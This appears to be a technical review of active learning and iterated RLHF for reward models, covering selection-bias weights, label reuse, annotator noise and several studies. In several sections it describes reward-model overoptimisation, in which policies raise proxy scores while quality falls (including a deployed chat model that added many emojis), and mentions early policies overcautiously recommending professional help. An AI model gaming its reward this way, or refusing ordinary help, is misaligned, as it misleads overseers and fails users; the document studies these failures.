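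### Weighting the labels

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights that remove this bias. Let N be the number of pairs in the pool and M the number of labels. Let q_m be the probability with which the developer picked the m-th pair from those still unlabelled. The loss on that pair gets the weight

v_m = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) q_m) − 1]

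Under random selection, q_m is 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1. A pair gets a larger weight when the selection rule was less likely to pick it.

Suppose a pool has two hard pairs, on which the reward model's loss is 1.5, and eight easy pairs, on which it is 0.2. The average loss is 0.46. The developer draws two pairs, one after the other, and each hard pair is six times as likely to be drawn as each easy one. If the first pair is hard and the second is easy, their weights are 0.41 and 1.56, and the weighted average loss is (0.41 × 1.5 + 1.56 × 0.2)/2 = 0.46.

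| Pairs drawn | Probability | Plain average loss | Weighted average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, hard | 26% | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Hard, easy | 34% | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| Easy, hard | 25% | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Easy, easy | 15% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Mean over all draws | | 0.92 | 0.46 |

The plain average is twice as high as it should be, while the weighted average is correct on average and varies much less because the selection probabilities are nearly proportional to the losses. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if they were exactly proportional, the weighted average would equal the pool average after any number of draws. This isn't possible in practice because the losses depend on labels the developer doesn't have yet. If the probabilities are far from proportional to the losses, the weights can make the estimate noisier.

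The correction works only if every unlabelled pair has some chance of being selected. If the developer in this example never picked an easy pair, the weighted average would be 0.30, because it would omit the easy pairs' share of the loss. Taking the b highest-scoring pairs violates this condition, but drawing pairs with probability proportional to their scores satisfies it if no score is zero.

Another option is to pick a random pair some of the time and the top-scoring one otherwise. This removes the bias but wastes many labels. With 1,000 labels from a pool of 20,000 and a 10% chance of a random pick, the roughly 100 random pairs get weights between 9.5 and 10, and the other 900 get weights of at most 0.05, so the weighted loss depends almost entirely on the random pairs.

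### When the bias does no harm

Farquhar and colleagues then trained models with the weights. In linear regression, the weights lowered the loss on new data. In a neural network with about 80,000 parameters that classified handwritten digits, they slightly worsened both loss and accuracy. In further tests with pictures of clothing, with another type of network and with equal numbers of each digit, the weights made little difference or did slight harm.

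The proposed explanation is that two errors partly cancel. Overfitting makes a network's training loss too low as an estimate of its loss on new data, and selecting hard examples makes it too high. On the digits, the two errors were about the same size, so removing one left the other in full. In linear regression there was little overfitting to cancel.

None of these experiments used preference labels, but the explanation suggests that the weights might help most with a linear head trained on thousands of labels, because it overfits little and can't represent every preference. They might help least with a full language model trained for several passes over a small dataset. The weights also correct only for differences between the labelled data and the pool. If the reward model will score responses from a later policy, the difference between the pool and those responses may matter more than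 the bias the weights correct.

### Labels chosen for another model

Labels are expensive and developers replace models often, so a dataset selected by one model may have to be used to train another. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested this kind of reuse on text classification with three types of model that were standard before large language models: a support vector machine, a convolutional network and a recurrent network. Each model started from the same random 2.5% of a dataset and selected further texts by uncertainty. The researchers then trained all three types on each selected dataset and compared them with models trained on the same number of randomly chosen texts, averaging the results over ten runs.

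The results after labelling 20% of the pool cover 12 cases in which a model trained on data it had selected itself and 24 in which it trained on data another model had selected. Models trained on their own selections were more accurate than with random data in 10 of the 12 cases, and the average gain across all 12 was about 0.5 percentage points. Models trained on another model's selections were more accurate than with random data in only 10 of the 24 cases, and their accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower. On film reviews, the recurrent network reached 67.2% accuracy with random texts but 65.1% with texts chosen by the support vector machine.

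A likely reason is that a text near one model's decision boundary may be easy for another, which then gains little from the label but still has to train on an unrepresentative dataset. But when the task was to find names of people, places and organisations in text, all four transfers between models beat random selection, by 0.4 to 1.1 points.

These models learned mostly from the labelled texts, whereas modern reward models start from language models that share a lot of knowledge. Different reward models may therefore be uncertain about more of the same examples, so labels selected for one should be easier to reuse for another.

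### ActiveUltraFeedback

*ActiveUltraFeedback* provides newer evidence on this, because the model that selects the pairs isn't the one that trains on the finished dataset. The selector is a frozen network of 4 billion parameters with 20 small networks on top. Melikidze and colleagues ran it over about 60,000 prompts in batches of 64. They then used the resulting dataset to train two models with 8 billion parameters each, from a different model family. They trained one as a reward model and fine-tuned the other with DPO to write better responses.

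The selector's frozen network is an existing reward model, so the label counts exclude the preference data used to train it. A developer without such a model might save fewer labels.

The table compares eight ways of choosing two of the 30 responses to each prompt. The language model that served as annotator scored quality from 1 to 5. The gains are in percentage points over the starting model, on four tests of the fine-tuned model and one test of the reward model, RewardBench 2.

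| Method | Pair it chooses | Winner's quality | Loser's quality | Fine-tuning gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain preference | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DTS | Two responses that might each be the best | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | A strong response and a close rival | 4.86 | 4.68 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
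| DRTS | One that might be the best and one that might be the worst | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible difference | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| MaxMin | The annotator's best and worst of all 30 | 4.93 | 1.61 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | One response each from a large and a small model | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

MaxMin saves no labelling, because the annotator has to score all 30 responses. DeltaQwen needs no annotator, because it counts the larger model's response as the better one. It worked well for fine-tuning but produced by far the worst reward model. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor reward model to DeltaQwen always comparing the same two models.

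The fine-tuning result is solid. Over five repeated runs, DRTS and DeltaUCB gained 11.4 and 10.1 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Much of this came from AlpacaEval 2, one of the four tests, but in the main comparison they still gained an average of 8.3 and 6.7 points on the other three, compared with 3.6 for random selection. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs they selected worked better than training on 60,000 random pairs. Reward models needed about 40,000 actively selected pairs to match the results of training on the full dataset without active selection, which is only about a third fewer pairs.

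Even that smaller benefit for reward models is uncertain. In the five repeated runs, the average reward model gain was 27.7 points for DRTS and 28.2 for DeltaUCB, about the same as the 27.8 for random selection in the main comparison. Tuning may explain why DRTS and DeltaUCB scored higher in the main comparison. Random selection has no settings to tune, but Melikidze and colleagues chose the selector's settings from 12 combinations based on results on the evaluation tests, separately for fine-tuning and reward modelling.

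Picking the best of 12 results raises the reported score even if the settings make no difference. If one run has a standard deviation of 1.1 to 2.5 points, as in the repeated runs, the best of 12 will be on average 1.8 to 4.1 points above the mean by chance. DRTS beat random selection by 3.4 points, which is within that range, and DeltaUCB beat it by 6.1, which is above the range. DeltaUCB also led by 2.3 to 3.9 points on three other sets of prompts, so it may have a small real advantage.

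### Why large differences did well

Near-ties have the largest value of p(1 − p), but the Fisher information of a pair also depends on how much the two responses differ. In the earlier one-feature example, the most informative comparison was therefore one that the better response wins 92% of the time.

Melikidze and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that clear differences give cleaner labels. MaxMinLCB chose pairs of responses that differed in quality by only 0.18 points on average, so a small annotator error could reverse the label. The average difference with DRTS was 2.78 points. A model being fine-tuned also learns more about what to avoid from a clear pair than from two nearly perfect answers.

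DRTS's performance also depends on which models are in the pool. When Melikidze and colleagues restricted the pool to the 15 largest models, DRTS did much worse at fine-tuning, but with the five largest and five smallest it did nearly as well as with all 30. A developer who samples every response from one policy may not have such large differences to choose from. This may partly explain why Yang and colleagues, who sampled this way, got better results from close pairs.

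The experiment is weaker evidence against near-ties than it seems, because none of its methods selected pairs for being close. DTS and MaxMinLCB are designed to find the best response, so they compare strong answers with one another and leave the reward model with few examples of bad ones. InfoMax selects for uncertainty, which it found mostly in small, erratic models, whose winning responses scored only 3.67. InfoMax did badly for fine-tuning, but for reward modelling it did slightly better than random selection on three of the four prompt sets. An acquisition function that suits a reward model may therefore be a poor choice when the data will also train a policy.

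### Labels on close calls

If the true score gap is 0.2, 45% of labels favour the worse response, compared with 12% at a gap of 2. The Bradley-Terry model accounts for this difference, but some training methods treat all labels as equally reliable. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, for example, assumes a noise variance of 0.07 for every label. The actual variance is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that a given response is preferred. This is 0.25 for an even match, so the method gives labels on close pairs too much weight.

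Careless annotators are also harder to detect on near-ties. Suppose two careful annotators each pick the better response 95% of the time. They agree on 90.5% of comparisons, while someone who clicks at random agrees with either of them on 50%, so a few dozen shared comparisons are enough to identify the random clicker. On pairs where careful annotators pick the better response only 55% of the time, they agree on 50.5%, and telling that apart from 50% would take about 40,000 shared comparisons. A developer who selects near-ties therefore needs to add some clear-cut comparisons to each batch to check the annotators.

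Buying labels in rounds also carries the risk that the annotators or their instructions will change between rounds. Suppose new instructions in the fourth round tell annotators to penalise padding. If the acquisition function now picks mostly close calls, the new rule will be applied mostly to those. The clear comparisons already in the dataset still follow the old rule, and the developer may never buy new ones because the model predicts them confidently.

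The developer can detect such a change by having people relabel the same random comparisons in every round. With 200 comparisons, a fall in agreement with the original answers from 75% in one round to 63% in a later one is about 2.6 standard errors, more than chance would usually produce. The developer can then relabel the affected comparisons or drop the old ones. Without this check, the change would look as if the reward model had stopped improving.

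### Sending suspected errors to people

In 2025, Yifei Xu and colleagues published RLTHF (reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback), a method in which people correct a language model's labelling mistakes. The language model first labels all the comparisons, and a reward model trains on those labels. The distribution of the reward model's scores shows which labels are probably wrong, and people correct those. The reward model then trains on the corrected data, and the cycle repeats. On two standard datasets, one of conversations and one of summaries, they report matching full human annotation with 6% to 7% of the human effort.

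People can correct more errors by checking the labels most likely to be wrong than by checking labels at random. Suppose a language model labels 10,000 comparisons and gets 1,000 wrong, and people can check 700. If the developer picks the 700 at random, people find and fix about 70 errors, and 9.3% of the labels stay wrong. If the developer instead picks 700 labels flagged as likely errors, and 80% of those are wrong, people fix 560, which leaves 4.4% of all the labels wrong.

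The reward model's confidence can reveal wrong labels only if they stand out from the rest of the data. If the language model that labels the data always prefers longer answers, the reward model can learn the same preference and give the wrong labels high confidence. It can also memorise isolated errors, which makes them harder to find. Having people check a random sample of the high-confidence labels would show how many errors the reward model misses.

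### When random selection did as well

Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving reported an early negative result for active learning in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022). They trained an ensemble of reward models, each with a different random sample of the labels and a different starting point for its last layer. Active learning with this ensemble did no better than random selection. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so responses given a 70% chance of winning won about 70% of the time. But the amount its members disagreed with each other was only weakly related to the ensemble's errors.

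Weak uncertainty estimates can remove most of the benefit of selection. Suppose a developer scores candidate pairs and labels the top 5%. If scores and usefulness were normally distributed and perfectly correlated, the selected pairs would be about 2.06 standard deviations more useful than average. With a correlation of 0.2, the advantage would fall to 0.41 standard deviations, and choosing many similar pairs in one batch could easily cancel it out.

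Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained language model, and suggested pretraining several. That would be very expensive, and it may be unnecessary. Asghari and colleagues did better than random selection with an ensemble of 100 small networks on one shared model, though they used far more labels and a simulated annotator.

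The subspace-inference paper tested whether better uncertainty estimates make selection more useful. It compared five ways of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 labels per run and 12 runs per task. The simulated labels followed the Bradley-Terry formula, and about 5% to 15% of them favoured the worse behaviour, although an appendix describes labels that always favour the higher reward. The table gives the average gain from active selection over a whole run, measured by how well the reward model predicted new labels.

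| Way of representing uncertainty | Gain over random selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Sampling the last layer's weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| Filtering in a subspace (the paper's own method) | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

The ensemble gained most from active selection but still did worse than the paper's own method, by 0.05 when both used it. By subtraction, the paper's method with randomly chosen labels was about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble with actively chosen ones. In these tasks, the method of learning from the labels made more difference to performance than how the labels were chosen.

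These results used information gain, the excess entropy that measures disagreement between models. Active selection no longer helped the two strongest methods when it used variance or plain entropy instead. A negative result for one acquisition function may therefore not hold for another.

The researchers suggest that active selection failed on the crowdworkers' labels because the workers had different preferences, while every method assumed a single set. If half the workers preferred a fast robot and half a steady one, each group might label consistently, yet the combined labels would split evenly on many pairs, and buying more labels would not resolve the split.

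This explanation is plausible but untested. Ordinary mistakes would also produce conflicting labels, and 60 labels may be too few to average them out. Having one person label all the comparisons would separate the two explanations. If active selection then beat random selection, differences between people would be the more likely cause. If people do differ, the reward model needs some information about who is answering, because a better acquisition function can't resolve a real difference of opinion.

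Random selection is also harder to beat when most candidates in the pool are about equally informative, because even a perfect selection rule then has little to gain. This may partly explain why Oh and colleagues found no consistent advantage for active selection in their language-model experiments, since the responses they compared came from a single model.

### A test set that selection hasn't touched

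Accuracy on the selected pairs is a poor measure of how good a reward model is. If the acquisition function picks pairs on which people split 55 to 45, even a perfect model correctly predicts only 55% of the labels. The same model might predict 75% of the labels on random pairs. Scores on selected pairs also can't be compared between acquisition functions, because each function produces a different test set.

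The developer should therefore set aside a random sample of comparisons before selection begins, using the kind of prompts and responses the model will score in use. If the budget is 10,000 labels, a test set of 1,000 leaves 9,000 for training. Lowell and colleagues point out that this partly defeats the purpose of active learning, since checking that selection works requires the random labels that selection was meant to save.

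The developer can use the same labels for evaluation and training by testing the model on them first. Suppose each batch of 500 comparisons includes 50 chosen at random. The current model predicts all 50 before it trains on them, so after ten rounds the developer has 500 test results on labels the model had not yet seen, and every label has also contributed to training. However, the results come from ten successive models, and only the last 50 measure the latest of these.

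Choosing the test pairs actively, and correcting for the selection, can also reduce the number of test labels needed. Farquhar and colleagues recommend their weights for this purpose even with neural networks, because overfitting can't distort the result if the model hasn't trained on the test labels. Each pair's probability of selection should be as close as possible to proportional to its expected loss. If the probabilities are poorly chosen, a few labels with very large weights can dominate the result.

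### A fair comparison with random selection

The random baseline should use the same candidate pool, starting weights, number of updates and total number of labels, including the seed set and any labels used for tuning. The developer should tune the baseline's learning rate and number of passes separately, because random data may need different settings from a dataset full of hard pairs.

Tuning the acquisition function is much easier with simulated labellers than with human ones. Each setting selects different pairs, so trying 12 settings with 10,000 labels each could require up to 120,000 labels. A simulator can supply them for almost nothing, but a developer who pays people usually gets one attempt. Choosing the settings on one dataset and testing them once on another gives the fairest estimate of the results that developer can expect.

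Each comparison also needs several complete runs, each from a new seed set. Early selections affect later ones, so retraining the final model on the same dataset misses part of the variation. When Melikidze and colleagues retrained only the reward model with different random seeds, its score had a standard deviation of 1.1 points. When they also repeated the DRTS selection, it was 2.5 points, even though the candidate responses and their quality scores stayed the same.

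With a standard deviation of 2.5 points and five runs per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a two-point lead could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 13 runs of each method. Using the same seed sets and test comparisons for both methods can reduce the number of runs needed, because some of the variation affects both methods equally.

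The developer should also decide in advance how many labels each method gets before they are compared. A method can lead after 1,000 labels and trail after 5,000, so reporting only the most favourable point exaggerates the gain. If the dataset is likely to be used after the current reward model is replaced, at least one comparison should use a different model, trained separately on the selected data and the randomly sampled data.

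## Cycles that also retrain the language model

As a policy trains against a reward model, its responses score higher but gradually stop resembling the ones people labelled. The reward model is then least reliable on the responses it scores most often. If the cycle also retrains the policy, each round has to make the reward model more precise and keep its training data close to the policy's current responses.

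### How a rising score can lower quality

Suppose a policy writes explanations whose true quality depends only on the number of examples, x, and equals 3x − x²/2, which peaks at three examples. The original policy includes zero, one or two examples, and within that range more examples are better. A reward model with a single weight, trained on labels for these responses, learns to add about 2 points per example. The table shows what happens as training pushes the policy to add more examples, with all changes measured relative to an explanation with one example.

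| Examples | Change in the reward model's score | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | +2 | +1.5 |
| 3 | +4 | +2 |
| 4 | +6 | +1.5 |
| 5 | +8 | 0 |

Up to three examples, the score and the quality both rise. Beyond that, the score keeps rising while the quality falls, which is overoptimisation. At five examples, all of the improvement in quality is gone.

An acquisition function can easily miss this. Given one explanation with four examples and another with five, the reward model predicts that 88% of people will prefer five, although 82% prefer four. The entropy of the prediction is low, at 0.37, and an ensemble trained on the same labels would probably make the same mistake, so selecting by entropy or disagreement would tend to skip this pair. A random sample of the new policy's responses would contain many pairs like it, and each label that contradicts the prediction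 would produce a correction of strength 0.88. New labels on new responses can therefore repair the reward model without active selection.

Developers can also limit how far the policy moves from the original. They usually measure the change with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln[p(y given x) / p₀(y given x)] over responses from the new policy p, where p₀ is the original policy. Training subtracts β times this divergence from the reward. A large β prevents the worst overoptimisation but also gives up some improvement. In the example, a penalty that kept the policy at two examples would lose a quarter of the possible gain.

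### Reweighting the old labels

More labels on the original policy's responses may not solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that even unlimited labels on those responses can lead to the wrong policy if the reward model can't represent human preferences exactly. In that case, the weights that best fit the original responses generally differ from those that best fit later ones. In the example, a million labels on explanations containing at most two examples would still give a weight of about +2.

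Their remedy uses the old labels but changes how much each one counts. A label on responses A and B gets the weight

[p(A) p(B)] / [p₀(A) p₀(B)]

so if training has made both responses twice as probable, their label counts four times as much. The developer retrains the reward model with updated weights after a set number of policy updates. On a summarisation task and a chatbot task, this did better than standard RLHF without any new labels.

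However, the weights can become extreme. If two responses have 100 tokens each and every token has become 5% more probable, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, and a handful of labels can dominate the loss. Raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1 reduces this problem but corrects less of the shift. A power of 0.1 reduces the weight of 17,000 to 2.7. Reweighting also can't make up for missing data. If no labelled explanation contains more than two examples, the reward model can't learn from those labels that a fourth example does harm, however they are weighted.

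### Fresh labels without active selection

The best evidence with human labels comes from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers talked to it and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. The researchers collected these comparisons in three stages:

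- 44,000 on responses from a model that had not yet gone through RLHF.
- 52,000 on responses that an early reward model had picked, usually from 16 candidates.
- 22,000 on responses from RLHF policies, which they updated roughly every week for about five weeks.

They then compared two reward models trained on equal numbers of labels. One was trained on the 44,000 comparisons from the first stage, and the other on about 15,000 from each stage. They trained a policy against each reward model with the same settings, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the mixed data. Nobody had chosen the comparisons for informativeness, so the gain did not depend on active selection.

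This doesn't show that weekly updates were necessary, because half of the newer labels in the mixture came from the second stage. Bai and colleagues also think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so some of the gain may come from better labels.

The final reward model was less accurate on comparisons from later stages. It correctly predicted about 74% of test comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. As responses improve, the differences between them become subtler, so later labels are likely to be noisier. Policies also tend to produce less varied responses as RLHF continues. To counter this, the researchers often collected labels on several versions of the policy at once.

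More rounds of comparisons don't help if the annotators are answering the wrong question. To find harmful behaviour, crowdworkers tried to provoke the assistant and then chose the more harmful response. Their labels contained information about what to avoid, but little about how to answer a difficult request well. Some early policies overoptimised for harmlessness and recommended professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response in future.

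Developers who collect labels during policy training also have to decide when to buy them. Ziegler and colleagues set the number of labels collected after a fraction t of policy training to

s + (B − s)(1 − (1 − t)²)

where s is the seed set and B the budget. Halfway through training, they had therefore collected 75% of the labels outside the seed set, and the last quarter of training received only 6%. This gives the reward model most of its data early but leaves few labels for the final responses, which may be the furthest from the original ones.

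### Overoptimisation across four rounds

The Anthropic experiment compared two final policies, so it can't show how overoptimisation develops from round to round. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this with small models and a simulated annotator, which was a reward model with 7 billion parameters. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the annotator chose between them. The researchers then trained a much smaller reward model on these labels, and the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

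The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models had 70 million or 160 million. Every new reward model started from the same weights, so none had a warm start. The KL penalty was very weak. With β = 0.0001, it subtracted only 0.02 from the reward at a divergence of 200 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). At that divergence, each token in a 256-token response is on average about 2.2 times as probable under the trained policy as under the original.

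Wolf and colleagues compared several versions of three choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Labels for the reward model | The latest 1,000; a sample of 1,000 from all rounds; all labels so far |
| Reward for the policy | The latest reward model; the mean score of all reward models; their lowest score; one model with their average weights |
| Starting point for the policy | The original policy; the previous round's policy; a mixture of earlier weights |

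They ran most combinations eight times and tested the policies on 2,000 new instructions, using the simulated annotator's score as the measure of true quality. In the first round, true quality dropped sharply to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. Later rounds narrowed the gap between the trained reward model's score and the annotator's, but the gains were small after about three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds whatever choices they made.

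#### Which labels to keep

Training on all labels worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Training on a sample of labels from all rounds was slightly better than training on only the latest labels. The three methods had ranked the same way in the second round.

By the fourth round, the method that kept everything trained on 4,000 labels, while the other two trained on 1,000. A larger dataset also reduces overoptimisation, so the result doesn't show that an old label is as useful as a new one. But all three methods required buying the same 4,000 labels, and keeping them all only adds computation, so the comparison is fair for a developer with a limited annotation budget.

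The method that used only the latest labels gives clearer evidence about the effect of fresh labels. Its reward model was trained on 1,000 labels in both the first and fourth rounds, but in the fourth the policy no longer collapsed at high KL divergences. The main difference was which policy had written the labelled responses. There was no control with a single round of 4,000 labels on the original policy's responses, which would show how much of the gain from keeping all the labels came from repeating the cycle and how much from having more data.

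The explanations case suggests why old labels remain useful. Suppose the policy now writes four to six examples. A reward model trained only on this round's labels learns to subtract about 2 points per example. If the developer restarts the policy at one example, this reward model penalizes adding a second, even though that would be an improvement. Old and new labels together show that quality rises at first and later falls as examples are added. A reward model with a single weight can't represent this, because the two trends cancel and leave a weight of zero. A more flexible one can learn that the best number lies in between.

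Other systems also combine old and new data. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two cycles in which researchers added new human feedback to the old before updating the reward model. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) uses comparisons between responses from before and after a policy update. The policy did better when the reward model trained on a mixture of these and the initial comparisons than on either alone.

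#### How to combine reward models

Combining reward models from different rounds helped less. With 70 million parameters, averaging their scores or their weights gave about the same result as using the latest model alone. With 160 million, using the mean or the lowest score worked much better, and by the fourth round it came close to the result of keeping all the labels.

Taking the lowest score among several reward models can stop a policy from exploiting an error in one of them. Suppose two reward models give a flawed response scores of 5 and −1, and both give a sound response 1.5. The flawed response has the higher mean, 2, but the sound one has the higher minimum. The developer has to put the models' scores on the same scale and run every model on every response during policy training.

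#### Where to restart the policy

Restarting from the original policy in every round was the safest option. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with an average true score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. With the same method of sampling labels, results did improve from round to round when they restarted from the original policy, so the labels alone don't explain the failure.

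They attribute it partly to a loss of variety in the policy's responses, which also makes new labels less useful. Suppose 99% of responses share a bad habit. Among 1,000 random pairs, only about 20 would contrast a response that has the habit with one that doesn't, compared with about 500 if half the responses had it. After a severe failure, most labels may therefore go to pairs in which both responses have the same fault.

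Active selection might help here by finding the pairs that differ, but Wolf and colleagues did not test it. Restarting from an earlier policy is simpler, and active selection would require a lot of computation because the policy would have to write about 25,000 pairs to produce 500 useful ones.

The intermediate option calculates the new starting weights as

(1 − η) × previous starting weights + η × previous final weights

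With η = 0, the policy starts from the same point as in the previous round, and with η = 1 it starts from where that round ended. This method improved steadily, particularly with the larger reward model, but it did not catch up with restarting from the original policy, and it did not recover the most severely overoptimised runs. Wolf and colleagues suggest that it might catch up after more rounds, since restarting discards what the policy has learned.

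How far the policy moves between rounds of labelling also matters. Suppose the developer in the example keeps only the latest labels, continues from the latest policy, and trains it until the average number of examples changes by four. The average goes from one to five, then back to one, and the cycle repeats. If the developer instead collects new labels after each change of one, the average goes from one to two to three and stays there, because the labels collected at three show no benefit from using more or fewer examples. The system of Asghari and colleagues takes much smaller steps, updating after every 64 choices. But updating a large language model is expensive, so *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) assumes few updates and a large batch of labels for each.

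The models in Wolf and colleagues' study are tiny by current standards, and the same simulated annotator supplies the labels and measures the result, so the exact number of useful rounds may not carry over to large models and human annotators. The risk of continuing from a damaged policy seems more general, because no reward model can score responses the policy has stopped producing.

### Selecting among fresh responses

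If fresh responses help even when they are selected at random, active selection has to improve on random selection to be useful. *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested fresh responses with active selection on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The policy wrote four responses to each of up to 16,800 prompts, and GPT scored a small subset of the responses individually from 0 to 5, rather than choosing between pairs.

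The researchers trained an evaluator on these scores, used it to score the remaining responses, and paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt for DPO. They compared choosing examples to label at random with a method that spreads them out by minimising the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest selected example. One version of this method measured distance using only the prompts, and the other used the responses as well.

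The table gives the average gain over the starting policy, in percentage points, on AlpacaEval 2 and two versions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Labels | Random | Spread over prompts | Spread over prompts and responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.27 |
| 1,200 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| 1,700 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| 4,800 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The version that included the responses beat random selection at all four budgets, but only by 0.09 to 0.28 points on average. The standard deviations on individual tests were mostly between 0.2 and 0.8 points over nine runs, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Chen and colleagues recommend including the responses at small budgets and using prompts alone at larger ones, based on a pattern they found only after seeing the results.

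Using the labels to train an evaluator mattered more. An evaluator trained on 1,700 labels scored enough responses to build about 15,000 training pairs, and training the policy on these pairs raised its scores on AlpacaEval 2 and one version of MMLU by more than 1 point each. Training the policy directly on the 1,700 labels raised them by less than 0.1 points.

Some evidence also supports training the evaluator on the policy's own responses. With 200 training examples each, an evaluator trained on existing high-quality answers led to a policy that lost 5.7 points on a set of reasoning tasks, while one trained on fresh responses from the policy led to a gain of 1.3 points. On a version of the tasks that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the existing answers did better, but by only 0.3 points.

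More labels did not always produce a better policy. With random selection, the gain on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 1.42 points at 1,200 labels to 0.86 at 4,800, although the evaluator became more accurate. Chen and colleagues suspect overoptimisation, but the drop is small compared with the variation between runs.

The experiment had only one round, and its selection method used distances between texts, not earlier scores. It therefore tests whether a well-spread batch helps on fresh responses, but leaves open the main question about adaptivity, which is whether an updated reward model can choose better comparisons after the policy changes.

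### How often laboratories collect labels

Meta's older reports describe a regular cycle. For the chat version of Llama 2, the company collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, according to *Llama 2* (2023). Later batches were generally larger because there were more annotators and they worked faster. As the policy improved, annotators rated a much larger share of pairs as nearly equal.

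*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of labelling and retraining. Annotators compared responses from two different models, which helped keep the data varied, and rated how strongly they preferred one. Meta discarded comparisons with only a slight preference, many of which an entropy rule would select. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the suitable labels collected so far, but trained the policy with DPO mainly on the latest batches. This division makes sense if the reward model has to score many kinds of response while DPO works best on responses similar to the current policy's.

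Public information about Llama 4 is less specific. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, quotes a statement from the model card about using classifiers to select high-quality prompts and responses. The statement doesn't include the number of rounds or how often Meta collected human preferences.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent Meta paper, describes 15 versions of a language model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Four of its reward models were trained on all the data available up to 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024 respectively, so the updates were 25 to 41 days apart. The table shows their accuracy, in per cent, on the comparisons in each batch that annotators made by judging responses to existing conversations.

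| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

Each reward model was much less accurate on the next batch than on the batches it had trained on. On annotators' own conversations with the model, the September reward model was 50% to 51% accurate on the next three batches, no better than guessing. Adding new labels restored the accuracy without noticeable forgetting. The policy's changing responses are one likely cause of the drop, but users, product features and annotation tasks also changed over these months.

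Noisy test labels can hide such improvements. In a separate experiment, Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair. When they tested a reward model against one randomly chosen label per pair, its accuracy stayed around 59% to 60% after training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to about 71%. A developer who checks progress between rounds with one label per pair may therefore stop collecting labels too early.

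The system selects conversations partly for variety. It removes near-duplicates and balances the rest by features such as language, length and difficulty, using reward scores to measure difficulty. Nie and colleagues don't compare this method with choosing conversations to label at random.

They also report a case of overoptimisation in a deployed product. A reward model trained on user conversations preferred version 12 to the previous version 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%. A reward model trained on internal conversations preferred version 12 only 43.7% of the time. In a seven-day test with real users, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%, and the number of emojis had risen sharply. Engagement was the company's target, so this test doesn't show whether the responses were worse in other ways.

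Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large disagreement between the two reward models, as a warning. The next three versions stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. The team had also changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data, so the recovery doesn't show that 65% is the right limit.
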